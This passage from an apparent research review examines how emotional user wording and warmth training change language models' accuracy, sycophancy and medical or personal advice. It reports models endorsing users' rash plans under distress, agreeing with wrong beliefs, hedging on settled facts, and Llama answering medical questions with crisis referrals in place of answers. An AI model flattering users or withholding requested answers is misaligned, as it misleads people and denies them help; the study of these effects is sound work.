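|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 7 |
| Upset wording | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | 7 |

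Accuracy is 70% with both the calm and the emotional wording, so the mean change is zero, but the answers to questions 1, 2, 8 and 9 flipped. An upset person who asked question 1 got a wrong answer that a calm person would not have got, and the improvement on question 8 doesn't help them.

The flip share can't be smaller than the change in accuracy, but it can be much larger. Some flips have nothing to do with tone, because models generate text partly at random and can answer the same question differently on different tries. A careful tester therefore repeats the neutral question too, and checks whether emotional wording causes more flips than repetition alone. Most published tests report only mean accuracy.

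The flip share also determines how many questions a test needs. Each question contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the change in accuracy. If a share f of n questions flip, and gains roughly balance losses, the standard error of the mean change is about √(f/n). If 10% flip, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points for 50 questions and 1.3 points for 570. An effect must be about twice the standard error to be distinguishable from chance.

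### Large gains from small samples

The best-known early claim comes from *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), which introduced EmotionPrompt. The user adds an emotional sentence to the prompt, such as a remark that the task matters to their career. Reported improvements ranged from 8% to 115%. A gain of 115% must be relative to the starting score, and relative gains look largest when that score is low.

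Even in that work, emotional wording hardly affected arithmetic. In one table, a task that asked for sums had a perfect score of 1.00 with all 12 combinations of emotional sentences, while scores on another task ranged from 0.60 to 1.00.

A later result seemed to favour rudeness. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) describe their preliminary 2025 study, in which GPT-4o answered 50 multiple-choice questions. It got 84.8% right when the prompt was very rude ("You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?") and 80.8% when it was very polite.

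That gap is two questions out of 50, which is less than one standard error if 10% of answers flip. When Dobariya and Kumar repeated the test in February 2026, GPT-4o scored 82.6% with very rude prompts and 82.2% with very polite ones. They averaged ten runs of the same 50 questions, which smooths out the randomness in the model's replies but doesn't show what would happen with different questions.

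EmotionPrompt had the same problem. *Sticks and Stones*, by Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, reports that EmotionPrompt's estimates of 8% to 115% rested on 13 to 20 items, so one lucky answer could move a score by five points or more.

### Larger tests on larger models

Joshi and colleagues ran 28,000 trials on five frontier models from 2026, asking the same questions from four reasoning benchmarks with positive, negative and neutral wording. The models got 88.9% right with neutral wording. Accuracy with positive and negative wording differed by 0.04 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.34 to +0.42). For these models, whether the user is kind or hostile makes almost no difference to average accuracy.

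Models scored 1.3 to 1.4 points lower with both kinds of emotional wording than with neutral wording, but the differences fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. A check with irrelevant but unemotional text suggested that the models were reacting to the distraction rather than the emotion. Joshi and colleagues added this check after seeing the main result, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

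In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used sentences closer to what users write, such as "I feel like crying over this mess." They put one before each question in six benchmarks, covered six emotions, and tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. The changes varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. If a question is about why someone left a party early, a model might reasonably mistake the user's feelings for part of the story.

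Stronger emotional wording, such as "I am extremely sad" instead of "I am sad", made little difference on medical questions. On 219 of these questions, emotional sentences written by four graduate students had about the same effect as those written by GPT-4o.

Zhao and colleagues also tried putting the emotional sentence before, inside and after school arithmetic questions. Across four models, accuracy ranged from 1.8 points below the neutral score to 0.7 points above it. Paraphrasing the question lowered accuracy more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points. A study that rewrites a whole question in an emotional style is therefore likely to measure the effect of the rewording as well as the emotion.

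Zhao and colleagues warn that their near-zero averages often reflect small gains and losses that cancel out. To see whether the pattern was predictable, they trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. On five benchmarks, it did at least as well as the average of the six fixed emotions. This suggests that some gains and losses depend on the question and are not pure chance, although that average is easy to beat.

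### Where the studies disagree

Some researchers still report that positive wording helps, but in one such study the gains were smaller than the variation in the model's baseline scores. Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, tested GPT-4o mini with messages expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity. They wrote 17 themselves and had the model generate another 415. Accuracy on factual questions changed by between −0.1% and +2.2%, with the largest gain from encouragement. The baseline scores, measured without any emotional message, ranged from 89% to 93% across the comparisons, and the study includes no significance tests.

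The effect on feedback was much clearer. The generated messages of joy or encouragement made GPT-4o mini's comments on arguments, mathematics and poems more positive, and the insecure ones made them less positive. An author's nervousness doesn't make a poem worse, so this is a failure of tone invariance, though one that a test of factual accuracy would miss.

*Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* instead found that neutral prompts were generally the most reliable and that supportive ones made results more variable.

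The hardest results to reconcile come from two papers by Dobariya and Kumar. For the main part of *Mind Your Tone*, they asked four models 570 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects in seven tones, from sycophantic to threatening, and collected only the letter of each answer. In a follow-up, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), they again used 570 questions from those subjects but told the models to reason step by step. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst tones, in percentage points.

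| Model | Gap, letter only | Best / worst tone | Gap, step by step | Best / worst tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | Neutral / threatening | 1.2 | Rude / neutral |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | Threatening / neutral | 2.5 | Neutral / rude |
| GPT-5-nano | 11.1 | Neutral / threatening | 0.8 | Very rude / polite |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | Polite / sycophantic | 3.0 | Neutral / rude |

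Each model's best and worst tones changed between the two experiments. For example, threats worked best on Gemini 2.5 Flash in the first experiment, but neutral wording worked better than threats in the second.

The large gaps for the two small models mostly disappeared in a follow-up that let the models work through the problem. Working through it is a plausible cause, since Flash Lite's accuracy also rose from 60–73% to 85–88%. But the follow-up also made the emotional openings roughly equal in length and replaced the neutral condition, which had no opening, with a 20-word instruction.

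Even the tone labels are doubtful. The "rude" opening in the follow-up began, "Do not waste my time or give any extra text." It combines an insult with an instruction to be brief, and three of the four models gave their shortest replies to it. Across all seven tones, a model's average reply length varied by up to 44%. Kumar and Dobariya treat this as a cost because developers pay for each piece of text a model generates. Tone can also change how much the user has to read, even when the answer stays the same.

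### EMOFACT

Most of these experiments use questions with a short, fixed answer. EMOFACT, published in October 2026, covers a wider range of tasks. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, built it as follows:

1. They took 1,664 questions from ten existing tests, which cover arithmetic, logic, programming, general knowledge, medicine, truthfulness, honesty, sycophancy and safety.
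2. They wrote sentences that express sadness, anger, happiness or desperation.
3. They put one sentence before or after each question and left the question itself unchanged. Four emotions in two positions give eight versions of each question, or 13,312 in all.

One item is a request for the average of three typing speeds (47, 52 and 57 words per minute) that ends with a line about drowning in despair. The answer is 52 with or without that line.

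The researchers tested two small models, Llama 3.1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, each with about 8 billion parameters. They also tested two retrained versions of each, which the next section discusses. The table gives the original models' scores on most of the tasks, first without and then with the emotional sentence.

| Task | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.83 → 0.77 |
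| Logic | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.52 → 0.50 |
| General knowledge | 0.69 → 0.65 | 0.49 → 0.45 |
| Multiple-choice medicine | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.70 → 0.67 |
| Open-ended medical reasoning | 0.43 → 0.29 | 0.51 → 0.45 |
| Honesty under pressure | 0.36 → 0.47 | 0.62 → 0.71 |

The largest fall was in open-ended medical reasoning, where Llama dropped from 0.43 to 0.29. Nearly all of this came from emotional sentences placed after the question. Llama scored 0.42 with the sentence first and 0.17 with it last. Happy sentences lowered the score only slightly, to 0.39, while desperate ones lowered it the most, to 0.25.

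Llama sometimes pointed the user to crisis resources instead of answering these questions, though Shi and colleagues don't say how often. The same model did slightly better on multiple-choice medical questions when they came with an emotional sentence, so its medical knowledge was evidently still available. Llama more likely treated the final sentence as the real request.

The gains in honesty are more surprising. This part of EMOFACT pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise states as true, for example by asking for an article that proves the moon landing was a hoax. Honesty scores rose in all six models, by 0.05 to 0.24. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotional wording makes the models more careful.

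Honesty scores may also rise because the model changes the subject. A model that responds to a sad sentence with comfort, and never writes the hoax article, has not asserted anything false. If the scoring treats such a reply as honest, the same change of subject could raise honesty and lower medical accuracy. Llama's scores fit this explanation. Its honesty score rose by 0.24 and its medical score fell by 0.26 when the sentence came after the question, but both changed by only 0.01 when it came before.

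Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. The medical reasoning part has only 100 questions, so if 20% of answers flip, the standard error is about 4.5 points. Llama's 14-point fall is well outside that range, but DeepSeek's six-point fall could be noise. The arithmetic scores are also puzzling, since Llama improved by 11 points while DeepSeek got worse by six. Zhao and colleagues tested larger models on arithmetic from the same benchmark, and their scores changed by less than two points, which suggests that model size matters a good deal.

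### Patients and their tone

Patients often ask a chatbot what to do, and emotional wording seems to affect its recommendations more than its factual answers. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether a patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. GPT-4o rewrote patients' descriptions in a more emotional and colloquial tone, which the paper calls "colorful." With the original wording, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three physicians 91.7% of the time. The colorful tone lowered agreement by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15.9 for Qwen2.5-32B.

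Rewriting whole descriptions may have changed medical details as well as tone, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. Averaged over changes of tone and changes to the patient's stated gender, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5's by 13.0. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, but the researchers had selected the cases for that stability, so this result doesn't show that physicians ignore tone.

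Gourabathina and colleagues tested models that are now old, the best known being GPT-4o. Most of the models already recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and changes to the wording often made this worse. A model could therefore send an upset patient to a clinic but tell a calm patient with the same symptoms that they can stay home.

Newer models show smaller but still noticeable effects. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro whether to treat an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may never burst but is risky to repair. They gave each model every version of 67 real cases five times. The patient described the case neutrally, with fear of treatment, or with fear of leaving the aneurysm alone.

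Expressing fear of treatment changed ChatGPT's total of "don't treat" recommendations only from 38 to 37, but the recommendation switched for nine patients, five from no treatment to treatment and four the other way. This is a real case of the pattern in the ten-question example, though the near-even split could also come from randomness that five runs didn't remove.

Claude's change was too one-sided for that. When patients feared treatment, Claude switched from recommending treatment to giving a noncommittal answer in ten cases, and never switched the other way. Narayan and colleagues consider this a failure to give anxious patients clear guidance. But a patient's fear of surgery is a legitimate consideration when the decision is close, so some change is defensible.

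Narayan and colleagues also compared the models with the hospital's specialists. Excluding noncommittal replies, anxiety moved recommendations away from the specialists' decision 18 times and towards it 10 times. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence that anxiety makes the advice worse. The models' recommendations also changed without emotional wording. When a neutral case was changed from a clinician's description to the patient's own account, Gemini withdrew a recommendation to treat seven times and never added one.

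Models can adapt to a user's anxiety without changing the facts, at least in simulations. In *DischargeSim* (2025), chatbots explained hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients. Anxious patients got more supportive replies than emotionally distant ones, but scores for factual accuracy and completeness stayed fairly stable.

### Mood, belief and pressure

Upset users often express an opinion too, and opinions affect answers differently from mood. One of the factual questions Patel and colleagues used asks for the missing element in sodium bicarbonate (hydrogen), and the user adds that they think it is nitrogen. This gives the model a specific wrong answer to agree with, whereas "I'm having an awful day" gives it none. If the user's belief causes an error, the model should usually give the answer the user suggested, but an error caused by mood could be any of the wrong options.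 A tester can therefore often tell the two kinds of error apart by recording which wrong answer the model gave.

EMOFACT suggests that opinions affect answers much more than emotional wording does, at least for small models. In its sycophancy test, the original Llama and DeepSeek models chose the sycophantic option more than 90% of the time without an emotional sentence. Adding one made them very slightly less sycophantic.

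People seeking personal advice are often emotional and press for agreement at the same time. Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, tried to isolate the effect of emotion. Their simulated users announced a rash plan, such as quitting a job to live on writing that earned about $75 a month, and asked the model to agree. After it replied, they insisted that it tell them the plan would be fine. In one version, the user described the facts calmly over several messages. In another, the user gave the same facts while expressing burnout, loneliness or desperation.

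Distress raised the average endorsement of the plan from 18.6 to 31.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, across 324 conversations with six commercial models. These included a version that gave all the facts in a single message. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 25.0 to 47.6 and GPT-5.5's from 8.0 to 21.2. Claude Opus 4.8's score did not change significantly (10.1 to 6.9).

These figures probably overstate how much the advice itself changed. Shin and colleagues scored each reply on eight items worth up to four points each, and some of these, such as encouragement and supportive tone, measure how kind the reply is. The average rise is equivalent to about four points out of 32, which a reply could gain by giving the same warnings more gently. The distressed user also said they could not hold on much longer without writing, which is relevant information about how the job is affecting them, though their desperation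 doesn't make up for having too little money.

### Which answers stay the same

Tone has little effect on large models' scores on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, with average changes of about two points or less in most of the tests above. The same is probably true of general knowledge questions, though EMOFACT found that small models' scores fell by about four points. Few of these studies report how many individual answers changed, so the averages don't show whether a particular upset user would get the same answer as a calm one.

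Emotional wording changes the answer more when a small model has to answer without working through the problem, and when the question concerns a social situation. It changes the answer most when the model also has to decide what kind of reply to give, as in open-ended medical questions, triage, feedback on someone's work and personal advice. Some of the change in advice is legitimate, but replacing the answer to an ordinary medical question with a helpline number is not.

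In Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic results, paraphrasing a question did more harm than the emotional sentence did. This suggests that having one model rewrite each message in neutral language before another answers it could make calculations less accurate, even if a developer does it to protect them. Deleting the emotional sentence and leaving the question unchanged looks safer, provided the sentence contains no facts the answer needs.

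## Whether training for warmth costs accuracy

The experiments so far changed how the user sounded, but developers can also train the assistant to sound friendlier. If friendlier models make more mistakes, a person who only wants a fact is more likely to get a wrong answer because of warmth they didn't ask for.

The main evidence that training for warmth can reduce accuracy comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher made five models warmer and compared each with its original version.

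### Five models made warmer

The experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, the public collection of ChatGPT chats, with equal numbers of six types, including factual questions, advice and refusals.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep their meaning and facts the same. The researchers checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals.
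3. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach Llama 8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o to imitate the warmer replies. They kept the version of each model that had gone through the data twice, because further training added little warmth.
4. They put the same questions to the original and warm models: 500 each from tests of general knowledge (TriviaQA), common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) and medicine (MedQA), and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

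The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), the researchers' press release, gives the example of a question about whether the Apollo moon landings were real. An original model said yes, but the warm version said there were "lots of differing opinions out there".

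The researchers then added a sentence to each question in which the user expressed a feeling, described a relationship with the model or said how much was at stake. In some versions the user also suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
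| An emotion (average of three) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Most of each accuracy gap between the warm and original models was present even when users expressed no emotion or wrong belief. The gap widened by about 4.5 points when users expressed sadness and by about 3.6 when they stated a wrong belief, while anger and happiness made no significant difference.

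According to the study's abstract, error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. None of the average increases on plain questions is that large, so the range must describe particular models and conditions. The wording in the press release, "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", describes a relative increase instead. The average relative increase on plain questions was 60%, because the original error rates were often low.

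### Ruling out other causes

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the training had damaged the models more generally. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on school arithmetic stayed about the same, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who ran only these checks would have seen little wrong with four of the five models.

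Warm models wrote shorter answers (734 characters on average, compared with 877), and shorter answers tended to contain slightly more errors. Adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

In the most important check, the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. They were always lower than the warm models' rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. That figure was around 90% in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), before the researchers added GPT-4o to the comparison.

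People rated the warm models' replies as warmer than the original models', so the training evidently worked as intended. The way the study measured warmth during training may still be open to objection. It used an older model, GPT-2, to calculate whether a text was more likely to follow words like "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues found that this score matched people's judgment of which of two replies was more empathetic only 31% of the time.

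### The same training without the warmth

A more serious objection, from Shi and colleagues, is that the training conversations themselves can damage a model, whatever the tone of the replies. To test this, they rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. One kept ChatGPT's original replies, one used replies rewritten with the *Nature* study's instructions for warmth, and one, which they call adaptive, used a tone suited to each subject.

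They trained three models on each version, all with about 8 billion parameters. The table shows the change from the original model's scores, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is for training on the original replies, and the second is for training on the warm ones.

| Test | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | −14 / +2 | +1 / −3 | −27 / −23 |
| Common falsehoods | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
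| General knowledge | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Multiple-choice medicine | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |

The *Nature* study also tested falsehoods, general knowledge and medicine, and warm training raised errors on them by an average of 7.3 points. In the table above, the warm models lost an average of 5.9 points on them, but models trained on the original replies lost 6.3 and those trained on the adaptive version lost 5.8. Without the models trained on the original replies as a control, the warm models' loss would look like a successful replication.

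Shi and colleagues attribute these losses mainly to distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model trains on and the tasks it faces afterwards. Fine-tuning makes a model's replies more like the training examples but does nothing to protect skills that the examples don't use. ShareGPT consists of conversations with many turns, in which someone might ask for a poem, then a shorter poem, then a title. The tests consist mostly of single questions with definite answers. Training on the chats can therefore lower a model's test scores even if nobody has changed the tone.

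DeepSeek-R1's results fit this explanation well. Its developer trained it to reason at length before answering, and ordinary chat replies rarely contain such reasoning. After it learned to imitate those replies, its arithmetic score fell by 27 points.

### How far the two studies conflict

The main evidence against distribution shift as the only cause of the warm models' drop in accuracy comes from the cold-trained models. They learned from the same conversations but mostly kept their accuracy.

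However, cold training may not be a neutral comparison. A direct, concise style could itself help a model answer factual questions, and Llama 70B did improve with it. That benefit could hide some damage from the training data. Because GPT-4o's behavior became unstable, the researchers also had to lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) for its cold training to less than half that of the warm training, which gave the cold training less chance to do harm.

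The control in Shi and colleagues' study has a different weakness, which is that the writer changed along with the tone. An older ChatGPT wrote the original replies, and another model produced the warm rewrites. The adaptive version partly addresses this, since its replies were also rewrites and the models trained on it did no better.

The two studies also trained their models very differently. Going by the published settings, Ibrahim and colleagues gave their open models about 200 rounds of adjustment, while Shi and colleagues gave theirs about 500 at twice the learning rate. The cold-trained models were much larger, with 32 billion parameters or more. Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in both studies, didn't get cold training and was the one that lost general knowledge in the *Nature* study.

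Both results could therefore be right. Heavy training on chats may damage small models whatever the tone, while lighter training of large models may do little harm unless the replies are warm. Nobody has tested this directly. A direct test would involve training a large model on replies that the same writer had reworded in warm, cold and neutral styles.

The studies also used different kinds of questions. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for falsehoods and medicine, and a model that has to pick an option can't respond that opinions differ. They didn't test their ShareGPT-trained models on sad messages, so their results provide little evidence about the largest effects in the *Nature* study.

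### Warmth without any training

A system prompt, a set of standing instructions given to a model before the conversation, can make the model warmer without training it. Any resulting loss of accuracy therefore can't come from training data.

When Ibrahim and colleagues tried this on three models, accuracy often fell, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after training. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B, came when the user stated a wrong belief.

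Shi and colleagues tested eight prompts. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results with six of them. It lists the share of arithmetic and general knowledge questions answered correctly, and an empathy score from 1 to 5 for replies to counselling questions.

| Prompt | Arithmetic | General knowledge | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (no emotional language) | 0.915 | 0.732 | 3.67 |
| Light empathy | 0.896 | 0.740 | 3.91 |
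| Moderate empathy | 0.878 | 0.740 | 4.18 |
| Extreme empathy | 0.861 | 0.720 | 4.73 |
| Warmth prompt from the *Nature* study | 0.846 | 0.620 | 4.34 |
| Selective empathy | 0.904 | 0.746 | 3.35 |

Arithmetic accuracy fell steadily as the first four prompts got warmer. The *Nature* study's prompt lowered it furthest, by 6.9 points, or about 69 more wrong answers per thousand than with the plainest prompt. The test has 1,319 questions, so if 15% of answers switched between right and wrong, the standard error would be about one point, and a fall this large is very unlikely to be chance.

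The fall in general knowledge from 0.732 to 0.620 is less convincing. The test accepts only an exact match with the expected answer, so it can mark a correct but chatty reply as wrong. The extreme empathy prompt also produced more empathetic replies than the *Nature* study's prompt, yet it barely changed general knowledge scores. Something specific to the *Nature* study's prompt, such as its request for a conversational style, probably explains most of the fall.

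With Llama 3.1, by contrast, the *Nature* study's prompt raised the arithmetic score from 0.390 to 0.646 but halved the score in open-ended medical reasoning, from 0.434 to 0.217. Shi and colleagues suspect that the long, detailed prompt happened to help a weak model organise its working. If so, a prompt meant to change only the tone can also change how a model works through a problem.

In the abstract, they write that warmth "is not the root cause" of the decline. That is too strong, because GPT-4o-mini got worse at arithmetic without any training. In the conclusion, they make the more careful claim that much of the loss after ShareGPT training came from distribution shift. The evidence supports this claim, at least for small models.

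### Tone assigned by task

If uniform warmth can do harm, a developer could train a model to be warm only where it helps. Shi and colleagues built a smaller dataset to try this. Its 4,803 examples come from ten sources, each with its own tone. The researchers chose most of the sources to match a skill they later tested.

| Tone | Subject | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Mathematics, logic and legal questions | 39.6% |
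| Firm | Resisting pressure to agree | 14.6% |
| Professional | Medicine and safety | 29.1% |
| Warm | Emotional support | 16.7% |

GPT-4o wrote two replies to every prompt, one with uniform warmth and one in the assigned tone. The researchers then trained the same three small models on each set of replies.

With the new dataset, even uniform warmth did little damage to factual accuracy. Average scores on tests of falsehoods, general knowledge and medicine fell by 0.6 points, compared with 5.9 after warm training on ShareGPT. This supports distribution shift as an explanation for the larger drop, but the new dataset was also less than a third of the size, so the models had less training of any kind. Some of its examples also came from the training portions of the tests themselves, which gave the models practice in arithmetic, logic and medicine.

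The models may also not have become much warmer, which would limit what these results can show about warmth's effect on accuracy. Training on warm ShareGPT replies had raised Llama's empathy score on the counselling questions by 0.81 and DeepSeek's by 0.94. Uniform-warmth training on the new dataset raised them by only 0.14 and 0.09, and lowered Qwen's by 0.39.

Tone made a clearer difference to honesty under pressure, the test that includes the moon-landing hoax.

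| Model | Original | Uniform warmth | Tone by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

All three models were more honest with assigned tones than with uniform warmth. This test has only 125 questions, so DeepSeek's seven-point difference could be chance, but the other two differences are probably too large to be. The prompts were the same in both datasets, so distribution shift is a poor explanation here. The advantage may come mainly from the firm examples, which show the model how to disagree.

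Assigning tones also raised Llama's share of safe replies to harmful requests from 0.81 to 0.89, and its share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%, though the model still sided with the user more than 90% of the time. Emotional messages lowered the scores of both retrained versions of Llama by about 4 points on open-ended medical questions, compared with 14 points for the original.

Llama's programming score also fell from 0.43 to 0.32 with assigned tones, and its multiple-choice medical score fell from 0.59 to 0.55. Qwen gave fewer safe replies (0.85, down from 0.93). Distribution shift may again be part of the reason for the programming loss, since the dataset contains no programming. It can't be the whole reason, because Llama's programming score rose to 0.50 after uniformly warm training on the same prompts.

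The scheme's main limit is that it sets the tone by where an example comes from, not by what the message says. Every arithmetic problem gets a direct reply and every counselling question gets a warm one, so a model doesn't learn how to answer a mixed request, such as the one from the user who has 1,989 left and feels sick. Shi and colleagues suggest that later work could choose a tone for each message, but such a system would have to classify requests and would sometimes misclassify them.

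Their "selective empathy" prompt is meant to do this without training. It tells the model to be clear and concise on factual questions and to correct wrong assumptions directly. On emotional topics, the model should acknowledge the person's feelings in one or two sentences and then help. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini had the best general knowledge score of all eight prompts and an arithmetic score 1.1 points below the best.

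But its empathy score on the counselling questions, 3.35, was lower than with the prompt that banned emotional language. The model seems to have applied the instruction not to add "unnecessary warmth" even to questions that called for warmth. The prompt that best avoided intrusion may therefore have made the model miss more needs. Llama's empathy score rose slightly with the same prompt, so a developer would have to test such instructions on each model.

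### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4o is the most capable model that either study trained, and the version in the *Nature* study dates from August 2024. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a frontier model from 2026. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*. The statement included no figures and no mention of accuracy.

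The closest test on a recent model used prompts rather than training. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and with no such instructions. Its accuracy on 12,032 multiple-choice questions was between 53.0% and 54.3% in all four conditions.

The differences appeared when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. Final accuracy was 81.9% with the objective instructions, 59.6% with none, 44.7% with the mildly sycophantic instructions and 8.7% with the strongly sycophantic ones. This resembles the *Nature* study's finding that standard tests can miss the problem. But the sycophantic instructions asked for agreement as well as support, so the experiment can't show the effect of warmth alone.

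Like Cheng and colleagues, Naveed and Fain found that people rated the more agreeable assistants higher. In conversations about policy, participants gave the objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave agreeable personas to 13 open models with up to 20 billion parameters. The personas made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B much more sycophantic but had far less effect on GPT-OSS 20B and the much smaller Granite 3.3 2B, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Both training studies included Llama 3.1 8B, which may be unusually susceptible.

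Newer models seem better at being warm while still giving useful help. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) scored replies from 18 models by ignoring every purely supportive sentence and judging whether a useful answer remained. In each of the 130 scenarios, the user faced a hard constraint, such as a deadline or an eligibility rule. GPT-4o failed in 17.0% of them and GPT-5.4 in none. GPT-4o-mini failed in 32.3% and GPT-5.4-mini in 2.3%. The test doesn't check whether the remaining advice is correct, so a warm, detailed but wrong answer would pass.

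The type of training may also matter. Ariel and Laban compared versions of the open model OLMo-2 from successive stages of its training. When users were distressed and faced a hard fact, the model failed 52.3% of the time both before and after supervised fine-tuning. After training on pairs of better and worse replies, it failed 13.8% of the time. The *Nature* study used only supervised fine-tuning, so its results may not carry over to assistants that go through further stages.

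Further training doesn't automatically eliminate the loss of accuracy, though. In a small additional experiment, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards that mainly favoured empathy. Its empathy score on the counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 and its arithmetic score stayed the same, but its scores for general knowledge and honesty under pressure each fell by about six points. This was a single run on one small model, and the reward included no check of answers against the facts.

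## Where calculations, summaries and translations still involve judgment

Most of the accuracy tests above compare each answer with an answer key, which works for 15% of 2,340 because 351 is the only right answer. Many everyday conversions and lookups seem just as mechanical but have more than one defensible answer, so the assistant has to pick one, whether or not it tells the user.

### Hidden choices in simple requests

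Suppose a user writes, "My trailer can carry 3,000 kg. How many kg is 3.2 tons of gravel?" The answer depends on the ton.

- A US ton is 2,000 pounds, or about 907.2 kg. The gravel weighs 3.2 × 907.2 = 2,903 kg, which is 97 kg under the limit.
- A metric ton is 1,000 kg. The gravel weighs 3,200 kg, which is 200 kg over the limit.

Both calculations are correct, and both units are in everyday use. An assistant that replies only "2,903" in effect tells the user that the load is safe, and the user doesn't know there was a choice of units.

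Currency conversions have a similar problem. The rate in the news is usually the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, but a bank that takes 3% will give a traveller 30 euros less on every 1,000.

The choice of price index can reverse the answer to a question about inflation. Suppose someone's pay has risen by 40% in ten years and they ask whether it has kept up with prices. If one official index rose by 3% a year and another by 4%, their pay has risen more than the first index, which is up 34% over the decade, but less than the second, which is up 48%. Britain has two well-known indexes that differ in this way, and trade unions have often preferred the higher one in pay claims.

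Even a simple formula can lead to a disputed label. A person who is 1.70 m tall and weighs 70 kg has a body-mass index of 24.2. That is a healthy weight under the usual threshold of 25, but Britain's National Health Service uses 23 for people from Asian and some other backgrounds, who would be classed as overweight at 24.2. Rounding is usually harmless, but rounding a baby's dose from 0.45 ml to 0.5 ml adds 11% more medicine.

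*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) sorts incomplete questions into three groups that fit these examples fairly well. Some questions contain an ambiguous word, like "ton". Some leave out a necessary part, such as the date of an exchange rate. Others have a clear meaning, but the answer depends on the perspective or level of detail chosen, as with the weight threshold and the rounding.

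The user's mood can also affect the result through these hidden choices. If an assistant applied the lower threshold only to people who sounded anxious about their weight, each reply would be defensible by itself, and a test that accepted either label would miss the problem. Some evidence suggests that charged wording can affect such choices. *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested eight models by asking them to translate recipes without specifying the target language. Changing one word in the request, for example from "neighbour" to "enemy", changed the models' behavior. Chinese models tended to choose a language without comment, while Western ones gave vague justifications. Few real users leave out the language, so the study shows only that the effect is possible.

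### When the assumption is part of the answer

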